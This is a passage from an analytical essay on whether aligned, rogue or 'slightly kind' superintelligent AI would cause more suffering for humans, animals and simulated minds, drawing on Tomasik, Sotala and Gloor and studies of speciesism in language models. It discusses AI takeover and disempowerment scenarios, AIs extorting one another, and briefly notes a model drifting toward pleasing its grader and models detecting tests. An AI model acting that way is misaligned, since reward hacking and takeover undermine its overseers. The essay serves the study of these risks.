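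Eckerström Liedholm estimated that if AI went well for humans, there was about a 30% chance it would also go well for animals. His main reason is that an AI aligned with the average person's present values would adopt values that permit factory farms and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. If it then locked those values in, people would have no chance to widen their concern later. To count as going well for animals, their good experiences would have to outweigh their bad ones, by a clearly better ratio than today, while humans only needed to be no worse off than they are now.

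In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Michael Dickens (2026) gave estimates that imply a 70% chance that aligned ASI would be good for animals. He gave a 30% chance to futures where people have time to solve alignment thoroughly, perhaps by working out humanity's extrapolated volition, and thought these had an 80% chance of being good for animals. He gave a 15% chance to futures where something like today's methods works, and thought these had a 50% chance of being good for animals. The weighted average is (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) ÷ 0.45, or 70%. The two kinds of future differ mainly in whether success would mean copying people's present values or improving on them. A slightly kind misaligned AI would be a third case, because its makers would have failed at alignment altogether, so neither the 80% nor the 50% applies to it directly.

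Slightly more voters seem to have disagreed with the statement than agreed. Many who disagreed pointed out that technology has made people richer and healthier but has also created factory farms. Supporters mostly replied that a rich enough society will find cheaper ways to make meat. Hannah McKay, who studies animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, doubted that better technology would be enough, because regulators, politicians and shoppers also have to accept new kinds of meat. Survivors in a reserve might have no meat industry to protect, but they could still keep their old habits, and perhaps be even less willing to give them up after losing everything else.

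A participant called Jo_ questioned whether good intentions matter much. In his view, people have changed the total welfare of animals mainly through how they use land, which has little to do with how they feel about animals. People who love wildlife might therefore cause much more suffering than people who dislike it, because they would leave room for more animals that live badly.

### Wildlife on other planets

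Eckerström Liedholm argues that, from a suffering-focused point of view, an AI that serves people and ignores animals could add far more suffering than it could remove. The number of suffering animals on Earth can't fall below zero, but an AI could bring life to a vast number of planets or simulate vast numbers of animals. Several others in the debate also feared that people would spread wildlife to other worlds out of love for nature.

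Wild animals could survive under a slightly kind AI even if it didn't care about nature itself, because people could keep them alive. For example, the AI could let people do as they liked with a billionth of the reachable universe, or about a trillion stars. If they turned one planet into a second Earth for every million stars, there would be a million Earths' worth of wild animals.

But people may not want to create wild planets. A commenter on *wild animal welfare in the far future* expects them to be rare because rotating space stations are much easier to build. Wild Animal Initiative's science director worries more about settlements on Mars than on Venus for a similar reason. Settlers on Mars would live on the ground, while settlers on Venus would have to live in something like floating stations high in the atmosphere, with less room for animals. Another participant replied that whole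 ecosystems could help to maintain a good atmosphere. An advanced AI could presumably do that with machines, so the danger comes mostly from people who want wild planets for their own sake.

### What a rogue AI would do to animals

Participants in the thread Tremlett (2026), *AGI & Animals*, disagreed about what a rogue AI would do. Jim Buhler thought it would probably end farming as a by-product of killing or disempowering people. Another commenter feared that it would also harvest all living matter for its own use. Dickens suggested that a vindictive superintelligence might fill the universe with energy-efficient, animal-like beings that did nothing but suffer. *wild animal welfare scenarios for ai doom*, an earlier post, noted that it is often unclear whether the futures people call "doom" would kill wild animals.

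Jo_ thought that both rogue and friendly AIs would be good for animals in most scenarios, assuming that animals' lives are now mostly bad. The rare bad scenarios could still outweigh the rest. He put the chance that a rogue AI would spread animals to other planets at 0.1% or perhaps much less, and thought a friendly AI was at least ten times as likely to do so.

Toby Tremlett, who hosted the live discussion *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), tentatively countered that most AIs able to fill planets with wildlife might be rogue, because only extremely capable AIs could remake planets and more capable AIs are harder to align. But this doesn't show that most wild planets would come from rogue AIs. If rogue AIs were ten times as common as friendly ones at that level of capability, and friendly ones were ten times as likely to spread animals, the two kinds would be equally likely sources of wild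 planets. Jo_ wasn't convinced that alignment gets steadily harder with capability, and he feared that much weaker AIs, or even people without AGI, might manage to spread life.

These accounts mostly describe AIs that either serve people or don't care about them at all. A slightly kind AI could resemble either, depending on what it cares about. An AI that looked after people in stations would keep few animals, but one that liked wilderness and devoted more than a billionth of its resources to it might create more wild animals than any human government would.

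### How models rank people and animals

Language models offer some evidence about what an AI might learn from people's attitudes to animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of whether models discriminate against animals because of their species.

In the first test, researchers showed 17 models 1,003 everyday remarks about using animals, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognized 86% of the remarks as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned remarks about fur more often (49%) than remarks about meat (28%), much as Western societies do. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical.

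The second study gave seven models tests that psychologists had already used on people.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speciesist statements, from 1 to 7 | About 3.6 on average | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Save one human or up to 100 dogs or pigs from drowning | Adults favoured humans, and children did so less | Nearly always saved the human |
| Give medicine to a human or a chimpanzee of equal mental ability | Favoured the human | No preference |
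| The same, but the chimpanzee has greater mental ability | Favoured the human | Five of seven favoured the chimpanzee |

The researchers' tentative explanation is that models care more about mental ability than species. On this view, models would save a human from drowning before 100 dogs because they assume that humans have richer minds. The same reasoning could lead a superintelligence to replace people with cleverer beings. But the medicine test stated each patient's abilities, which may have led the models to give those abilities extra weight. The researchers don't know whether models would give the same weight to an irrelevant trait if the question drew attention to it.

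In the third study, four models were prompted to continue short phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. They complied with about 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused about 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. An AI that learned this pattern would protect the animals people already love, but it might let surviving humans keep using the others for food.

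These answers are weak evidence of what a model would do with real power over animals. The researchers warn that the questionnaires may have been in the models' training data, and that the latest models may detect that they are being tested. The results also depend heavily on the form of the question, since the same models looked less speciesist than people on the questionnaire but more speciesist than people in the drowning dilemmas.

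A model may not have a stable ranking of animals. If it would save a dog over a pig, and a pig over a hen, it should also save the dog over the hen. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests moral choices for this kind of consistency, and notes that morally appropriate answers aren't evidence of any underlying morality.

Newer tests try to measure more than what a model says when asked directly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduces 26 questions about unfamiliar situations, meant to distinguish compassion a model has learned from phrases it has copied, but the model still only has to write a good answer. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for this, because they didn't check whether models with tools acted on concern for animals. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing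 animals, which is closer to what matters after a takeover. But like the experiments on concern for people, it probably couldn't detect concern as slight as a billionth.

People express concern for farmed animals in surveys, but most of them buy meat from factory farms. An AI that learned from people could learn to express concern for animals without acting on it.

### When saving the forest keeps the suffering

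Wild Animal Initiative expects conflicts over nature to become much more urgent if AI makes large interventions possible. Conservationists and animal-rights advocates generally believe wild animals are best left alone, though conservationists will cull one species to protect another and animal-rights advocates will protect animals from poachers. People who focus on suffering, by contrast, want to help a starving deer whether or not humans caused its hunger.

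Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering suggested in the symposium that people might tell a powerful AI to stop hyenas from eating baby gazelles alive, while keeping nature's beauty and complex ecosystems. The AI might vaccinate animals against painful diseases, or use contraception so that fewer young were born only to starve. Some conservationists would welcome that, but others would feel that the AI had turned the wild into a garden, as Rolston might have felt if Yellowstone had treated its bighorn sheep.

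An AI that cared slightly about the forest itself would have no reason to remove the ticks or soften the hard winters. It would keep them along with the trees, perhaps for millions of years. A conservationist could be deeply grateful for this, while someone focused on suffering might wish the AI had never cared about forests.

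## Do these futures hold more suffering than those of an indifferent AI?

To find out whether a slightly kind AI causes more suffering than an indifferent one, we have to count both the lives each preserves and everything else it does. Someone who wishes an AI had never cared about forests is comparing only a living planet with a dead one. An indifferent maximizer would leave Earth dead, but it would also fill the surrounding galaxies with factories, computers and research, and some of the minds doing that work might suffer. A slightly kind AI would do much the same with whatever it didn't give to people.

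### The five outcomes side by side

| Outcome | Likely population | Quality of life | Main source of suffering | Would an indifferent AI produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth left in sunlight | Up to about 10 billion people, plus animals | Much like today | Illness, ageing and violence, and whatever wild and farmed animals go through | No |
| Reserve | Anything from 500 people to 10²² | Excellent to miserable | Neglect and tyrants | No |
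| Stored or simulated people | 8 billion scans, with any number of copies | Nothing while stored, superb to hellish when running | Experiments, hostile buyers and threats | Possibly, for research or sale |
| Altered people | A few to many billions | Often content | Designs that ignore how the people feel | Probably not |
| Preserved nature | A million billion vertebrates and 10,000 times as many arthropods | Unknown, perhaps bad on balance | Hunger, disease, parasites and early death | Perhaps as specimens or simulations |

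The top figure for the reserve assumes that 10 billion people live around each of a trillion stars. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated that even if humanity never left Earth, it could expect at least 100 trillion future lives, though that figure isn't about life under an AI.

The "no" entries assume that no other civilization trades with the AI to keep people alive. Extinction under an indifferent AI might not be quick or painless. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik, who cares most about preventing suffering, notes that a rogue AI might take samples, save specimens and run laboratory experiments on living things before it destroyed the rest.

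If a reserve lasted long enough, the people in it would live more years in total than all humans so far, even if the population were tiny. *The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) estimates that humans have lived about 3.7 trillion years in total. A village of 3,700 people would match that in a billion years. Over the same period, a population of eight billion would live about two million times as many years. If one in two million of them was in agony at any given time, the years of agony would outnumber all the years that humans have lived so far.

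A reserve could therefore be a happy place for nearly everyone and still contain suffering on a scale without precedent in human history. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "net suffering outcomes" for futures in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones, and treats "astronomical suffering outcomes" separately. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population may be in hell, but the population is so large that this fraction suffers more than all life on Earth ever has. That threshold is higher than the total suffering in human history, because it includes hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering.

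### How much the preserved beings add to the total

Suppose that a share *f* of the AI's resources goes to the beings it preserves, and that each unit of those resources contains an amount *p* of suffering on average. Each unit of the AI's other resources contains an amount *r*. Then

total suffering = *f*·*p* + (1 − *f*)·*r*

If *f* is a billionth, the preserved beings matter to the total only when *r* is extremely small compared with *p*.

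| *r* as a fraction of *p* | Share of all suffering that happens among the preserved beings |
|---|---|
| A thousandth | A millionth |
| A millionth | 0.1% |
| A billionth | Half |
| A trillionth | 99.9% |

An AI would keep *r* below a billionth of *p* only if it had practically no use for minds that can suffer, or took great care over them. Most of its machinery would presumably feel nothing, but computers could hold far more minds than a reserve could. By the estimate given earlier, the 8,000 kg of matter that keeps one person comfortable in a body could run nearly 10²¹ uploads. At that density, *r* reaches a billionth of *p* once one part in 10³⁰ of the AI's resources is running minds that suffer as much as the average person in a crowded reserve.

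The same formula gives the difference between the two AIs. Write *r*ₖ for the suffering in each unit of the slightly kind AI's other resources, and *r*ᵢ for the indifferent AI's. The slightly kind AI then causes more suffering by

*f*·(*p* − *r*ₖ) + (*r*ₖ − *r*ᵢ)

If *r* is about a thousandth of *p*, a difference of one part in a million between *r*ₖ and *r*ᵢ matters as much as the whole reserve. Anyone who wants to minimize total suffering should therefore worry less about the reserve than about whether having some motives learned from people would make an AI run its factories and laboratories more cruelly or more gently.

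This is only an illustration, since nobody can measure *p* or *r*. It also assumes that suffering adds up across individuals, which Ryder rejects in his theory of painism. On his view, the comparison depends on the worst-off individual, who could be a prisoner in the reserve or a simulated mind in a laboratory.

### Suffering as a by-product of the AI's work

An AI that didn't care about suffering might still create a lot of it. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour. Sotala and Gloor think this suggests that pain might be the simplest way to guide it. An AI that needed robots or software agents to work for it could build them to feel pain if that made them work better. Sotala and Gloor call such minds "suffering subroutines".

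The workers might not feel much pleasure to make up for their suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing or attacking, while joy prompts open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI in full control of its economy would want workers to avoid mistakes, but it might not want them to build skills and friendships of their own. It could end up with vast numbers of workers who often felt fear or distress and rarely felt joy.

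An AI's research might also cause suffering. Besides running simulations of people, an AI might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate how common aliens are. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain conscious animals, those animals would suffer as wild animals have on Earth. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) also mentions warfare, since AIs expanding from different planets might eventually meet and fight. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* says the Center on Long-Term Risk is most concerned about this kind of conflict because the AIs might create suffering on purpose.

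There are also reasons to expect little suffering. Tomasik points out that an AI might need intelligent workers only while setting up a paperclip factory. After that, simple machines could repeat the same steps forever, without predators, hunger or quarrels. He partly agrees with the philosopher Susan Schneider, who has suggested that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, much as an experienced driver hardly needs to pay attention on a familiar road. Simulating a planet in full detail might also take a computer as big as the planet. The AI would then have to simplify the simulation, and the simplified creatures might not feel anything.

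Which of these arguments is right depends largely on what it takes for a mind to suffer, which nobody knows. If quite simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would create enormous numbers of suffering minds by accident. If suffering requires a special kind of self-awareness, it might create very few.

The AI's main goal also matters, because an AI that is easily satisfied may cause more suffering than a greedy one. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to spend nearly everything on paperclips, which feel nothing. Gloor, who credits the point to the researcher Carl Shulman, contrasts this with an AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip. Protecting it takes almost no resources, which leaves galaxies for research, defence and checking that the paperclip is still safe, and these activities could involve suffering. An AI that cared only about its own reward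 signal would be in much the same position, and OpenAI's o3 moved towards pleasing its grader as its training went on. However, an easily satisfied AI would also be easier to bargain with.

### Would a trace of kindness reach the AI's own workers?

Once a slightly kind AI builds a worker that can suffer, that worker is also an existing weaker being. If the AI's concern extends to its own creations, it might treat them better than an indifferent maximizer would.

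How much better these futures would be depends on what the AI would have to give up. Gloor considers an AI that wants to create as many happy minds as possible but will cooperate with people who want less suffering. He guesses that it might avoid most of the suffering in its workers and simulations while giving up perhaps no more than 15% of the happy minds. That would be a modest sacrifice for a compassionate AI, but it is 150 million times what a slightly kind AI would give up if it were willing to sacrifice only a billionth.

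A single delay would use much less of the AI's resources. With 20 billion galaxies in reach and three lost each year, an AI willing to give up a billionth of the total could wait nearly seven years. If it could design painless workers in that time, and they worked just as well as the others, it could use them everywhere from then on. But if painless workers were even 0.1% less productive, using them forever would mean giving up a million times more than the AI was willing to. An AI with this little kindness could therefore prevent a great deal of suffering that serves no purpose, but almost none that is useful to it.

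Human training could also leave an AI caring only about people, which Sotala and Gloor call anthropocentrism. Such an AI could look after eight billion humans while ignoring the suffering of all nonhuman workers and simulated animals. To show how strange human priorities have sometimes been, they cite people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women improper dreams. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, worry that even an AI with humanity's present values would preserve blind spots like this, because societies don't give enough priority to preventing suffering.

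An AI that cared about people could also be blackmailed with threats to harm them. If it would give up at most a billionth of its resources to protect them, a rival couldn't extort more than that. An indifferent AI would give up nothing, but it would have no scruples about making such threats itself if it met an AI that cared.

### Tomasik's made-up estimates

Tomasik has tried to put numbers on these possibilities, comparing a typical rogue AI with a "human-inspired" AI, roughly one that pursues human values. He calls the numbers "made-up". Their units are arbitrary, and negative numbers represent suffering.

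| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering in robot workers, virtual scientists and parts of the AI itself | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and other research | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would find crazy | −10 | |
| Finding ways to make the universe bigger or last longer | −100 | −70 |
| Wild animals preserved on Earth and elsewhere | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | | −3 |
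| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computers | | −15 |
| Ways to reduce suffering that nobody has thought of yet | | +50 |
| **Sum of the entries** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik expects human empathy to make research less cruel. But human values are more complicated than the goal of making paperclips, so pursuing them might take more workers that can feel. A happy simulated life also has to keep running, while a paperclip needs nothing more once the AI has made it. His −100 for simulations covers cases such as violent games with conscious monsters, or insects that spiders eat on the ceiling of a simulated party. He doesn't think most such simulations would be terrible, but he gives them a large negative number because people might run so many.

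The sums differ by only 18.2, so a small change to one guess reverses the order. If simulations that people value got −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI would score −208.2, slightly better than the rogue AI. Some rogue AIs might want to minimize something, such as cancer, and would therefore prefer a smaller universe. For them, Tomasik suggests replacing the rogue AI's −100 for enlarging the universe with about +50, which brings its total to about −60. Without the speculation about enlarging the universe, the totals are −110 for the rogue AI and −158.2 for the human-inspired one.

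Tomasik says that his analysis has huge error bars and that something he hasn't mentioned could outweigh all of it. He also writes that AI under human control seems more likely to be good than bad, although his numbers lean slightly the other way. The numbers still show where he thinks most of the suffering would be. Preserved wild animals account for less than a thousandth of the human-inspired AI's total, though they would seem like the most obvious source to people on Earth.

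A slightly kind AI partly fits the column for the rogue AI. Humans don't run its laboratories, so nobody can insist on gentler research or make use of new ways to reduce suffering, and human sadists would have at most a tiny share of its computers. But Tomasik's rogue AI has nearly random goals, while a slightly kind AI has picked up at least one motive from people and may well have picked up others. It might, for example, enjoy stories with real characters or want an audience.

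One could estimate the slightly kind AI's total by adjusting the rogue AI's −210. If the slightly kind AI ran a tenth as many human-style simulations as people would, the total would fall by 10. If it also treated its research subjects as well as people would, the total would rise by 20, to −200, which is slightly better than the rogue AI's. With three-tenths as many simulations, the total would be −220, which is slightly worse. These adjustments are as invented as the original numbers, and the ranking depends on them, which is a reason not to be confident about which AI would cause more suffering.

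### Near misses

The most worrying argument against human-like motives is about near misses, in which an AI has almost the right values but a small error causes more suffering than unrelated values would. Tomasik explains it in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In his simplest example, SignFlip, an AI tries to maximize *V*, a perfect description of everything humanity values. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake then turns *V* into −*V*, and the AI fills the galaxies with torment, which would be less severe if *V* were less accurate.

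Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory and independent checks would help prevent it, but people do make such mistakes. In 2016, staff on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked whether a warning email sent to its chairman, John Podesta, was real. A colleague meant to answer that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, so the typo did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have.

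MisconfiguredMinds is a slightly more realistic example. People ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. It might also leave out details to save computing power, and the imperfect humans might go mad in their strange surroundings. The AI isn't trying to make anyone suffer, so there would be far less suffering in each galaxy than after a sign flip. But it would try to make as many of these minds as it could.

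Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve in economics, which shows tax revenue at different tax rates. Revenue is zero at a rate of 0%, and also at 100%, because nobody would bother to earn anything, so it peaks somewhere in between. Likewise, near misses would hardly ever happen if nobody tried to align AIs, because the AIs' goals would have little to do with people, and they wouldn't happen if alignment worked perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere between these extremes, and more alignment work could raise or lower it depending on which side of the peak the world is on, which nobody knows.

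Tomasik also worries about explicitly teaching AIs to prevent suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth as much suffering as it possibly could. An AI that prevented suffering could remove at most that millionth, but one whose goal had flipped to maximizing suffering would create a million times as much. If the chance of a flip were greater than one in a million, the attempt would do more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering is good overall, at least among people who can do research on puzzles like this one, but he is less sure about building it into an AI.

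Tomasik also has doubts about the rest of the argument. An AI with misconfigured ideas about happiness might still know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate both if that helped its research. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create far fewer conscious minds than a well-aligned AI would. A future very close to SignFlip could be bad enough to outweigh these reasons for expecting less suffering, even if very unlikely, but he doesn't have a firm opinion.

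If a slightly kind AI is alien in every other way, a mistake about kindness could affect only the share of its resources that it spends on kindness. The AI might fill as many as 20 galaxies with miserable minds. That would be horrific, but an indifferent AI's research might cause as much suffering. A slightly kind AI is more dangerous if its *main* motives are also distorted versions of human ones. The AI in *AI 2027* that breeds creatures to approve of its work could want to fill every galaxy with them, and a small error in their design could make them all wretched.

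Probably the best reason to expect more suffering from a slightly kind AI than from an indifferent one is that its kindness would be some evidence of other human-like motives, since they would all come from the same training. This is weak evidence of more suffering, though, because the other motives could include mercy, and an AI could easily pick up one human preference among a million alien ones.

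### Making failure less terrible

Gloor thinks people who want to reduce suffering spent too long asking whether alignment work is good or bad overall. Alignment covers many kinds of work, and some could specifically prevent the worst failures. He calls such measures fail-safe because they are meant to reduce the suffering an AI causes if humans lose control of it.

One of his ideas is a backup goal. If an AI's main goal failed certain safety tests, the AI would switch to a simpler and less ambitious one. The designers would have to agree on the tests, make sure that the switch worked, and choose the backup carefully. Sotala and Gloor warn against giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, because rival AIs could then create suffering to blackmail it.

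Gloor also proposes dummy goals for early experiments that would be easy to program and interesting enough to test a system's intelligence, but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. He suggests working first on the safety of whichever kinds of AI would fail most horribly.

Sotala and Gloor describe a defence against sign flips proposed by Yudkowsky, in which developers avoid giving an AI a full description of human values. If the AI had no information about which futures people consider worse than death, flipping its goal couldn't make it aim for one. This would be hard to arrange for a language model, because its training data includes thousands of descriptions of hell.

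Tomasik would like failed AIs to stay on Earth. For example, an AI might aim to be 70% sure that it had made one paperclip and then cancel its plans to colonize space. But he thinks anyone who could reliably keep an AI from colonizing space could probably have controlled it altogether.

The proposals also assume that developers can specify an AI's goals, but training shapes those goals only indirectly, and nobody knows how to add a backup goal that would survive a takeover. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spitefulness, sadism and a wish to punish arise in language models and how to steer models away from them. This approach seems a more promising way to make failure less terrible, because developers could use it without first solving the rest of alignment.

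### How different moral views rank these futures

The ranking below assumes that the AI uses the rest of its resources the same way in every case, so only the fate of people and animals differs.

| View | Prefers | Fears most | Quick extinction or a decent reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority to preventing suffering | Scans that nobody ever runs, or people who can no longer suffer | Endless experiments or torture | Extinction |
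| Weighing happiness against suffering | A large and happy reserve | The same | Usually the reserve |
| Priority to people who already exist | Sunlight or a good reserve, with medicine | Torment for people now alive | The reserve |
| Concern for autonomy | Earth in sunlight, with people running their own affairs | People remade to approve of everything | Usually the reserve |

On a strict suffering-focused view, every life in the reserve risks adding suffering that no amount of happiness can offset. Preserved nature looks especially bad if most animals' lives contain serious suffering. But someone with this view should still care far more about *r* than about the reserve. They should prefer an AI that keeps ten billion people in moderate comfort and runs painless laboratories to one that kills everyone and doesn't care how its research subjects feel.

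Anyone who weighs happiness against suffering has to decide how much each counts. Suppose that in a reserve, one year of life in every thousand is agony and the rest are happy. If a year of agony counts as much as 100 happy years, the happiness outweighs the suffering by 999 to 100. If it counts as much as 1,000, the suffering narrowly outweighs the happiness. So even on fairly moderate views, whether the reserve is worth having can depend on a small amount of agony. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that avoiding the worst cases may be a top priority even for people who are optimistic about the future overall.

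Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, might hope that the AI would do something good with the rest of the universe. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Shulman that matter arranged to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible could outweigh everything else in the universe. Even a weak bias towards kindness could then lead to more happiness than suffering overall. A slightly kind AI might have such a bias, but only if it wanted to create new happy minds as well as look after existing ones. The risk of extortion weakens this hope, since an AI could threaten to use the same kind of matter to produce suffering.

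If people who already exist come first, their survival matters a great deal, and the billions of happy people who might be born later matter much less. But some fates are worse than death for the people who suffer them. In one survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most seriously ill hospital patients said that being incontinent, living on a feeding tube or never getting out of bed would be worse than dying. These answers may be too pessimistic, because people often adapt to such conditions better than they expect, but some people do choose to die where the law allows it. On this view, a good reserve would have to let people die when they wanted to, and the AI would have to refrain from restoring them from a scan.

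People who care about autonomy may find a future terrible even if it contains no suffering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes futures in which people are safe and comfortable but "existentially adrift", because AIs do everything worthwhile better. It calls this "ikigai risk", from a Japanese word for one's purpose in life. A reserve that left people real work and decisions would lessen the loss of purpose. If the AI remade people to be content, they might no longer be able to notice that loss.

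Autonomy can also conflict with preventing suffering. Gloor describes a future in which each person gets a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. If eight billion people divided a trillion stars equally, each would get 125. If one person in a million were a sadist, 8,000 sadists would own a million stars between them. With 10 billion people around each star, they could have 10¹⁶ victims, over a million times the number of people alive today. An AI that wanted to give people what they want would have to protect the victims from the owners.

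### Who could prefer extinction

The people most likely to prefer extinction are those who think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. They would prefer it even if they expected only a few of the billions of lives in a reserve to be terrible. Sotala and Gloor also describe an old idea, found in Epicurus and in Buddhism, that happiness is just the absence of suffering. If that is right, creating happy people achieves nothing, because they would have had no unmet needs if they had never existed.

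Another common intuition is that it is good to make existing people happy, but not to create more happy people. This doesn't support killing anyone, though it may sound like an argument for extinction. It fits better with looking after everyone now alive and letting them decide whether to have children.

Some utilitarians could accept extinction for the opposite reason, because they want as much happiness as possible and expect AIs to produce more of it than humans would. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. But such utilitarians would have little reason to prefer an indifferent maximizer unless they expected it to be happy. Someone who values autonomy might also choose death over life as one of the AI's approving creatures, but probably not over ordinary life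 in a reserve.

The case for preferring extinction is seriously weaker when an AI causes it, because the AI would remain, along with the suffering of its workers and in its experiments and wars. Extinction would remove only the preserved beings' small part of the total suffering. A plague that killed everyone, by contrast, would end human suffering and also prevent anyone from Earth from ever colonizing space. Survivors might even reduce the rest of the suffering. If the AI really did spend their share of resources on what they wanted, they could ask it to use some of that share to find less painful ways of doing its research, though nobody can say whether it would agree.

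Most people also want to live, and someone who gives priority to suffering has practical as well as moral reasons to respect that. Sotala and Gloor argue that people with different values should avoid choices that trade extinction against suffering and look for measures that reduce one without increasing the other, such as research on safer goals and better cooperation. Nearly everyone has a reason to help with that work. A group that worked towards extinction would be attacking the people it claimed to protect, and it would turn nearly everyone against it and make its concerns much harder to take seriously.

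Even someone who cared only about reducing suffering would have trouble knowing whether to make AIs more or less human-like. Making them more human-like might lead to gentler research or to a near miss, while making them less human-like might prevent a near miss but leave no one in charge who cares about suffering. In its *annual review and fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks can have unintended consequences, and it is developing methods to check whether its own work could make things worse. When Tomasik scored possible projects out of 10 for people who want to reduce suffering, he gave 10 to finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. He gave work on controlling AI only 4, partly because it might increase suffering.
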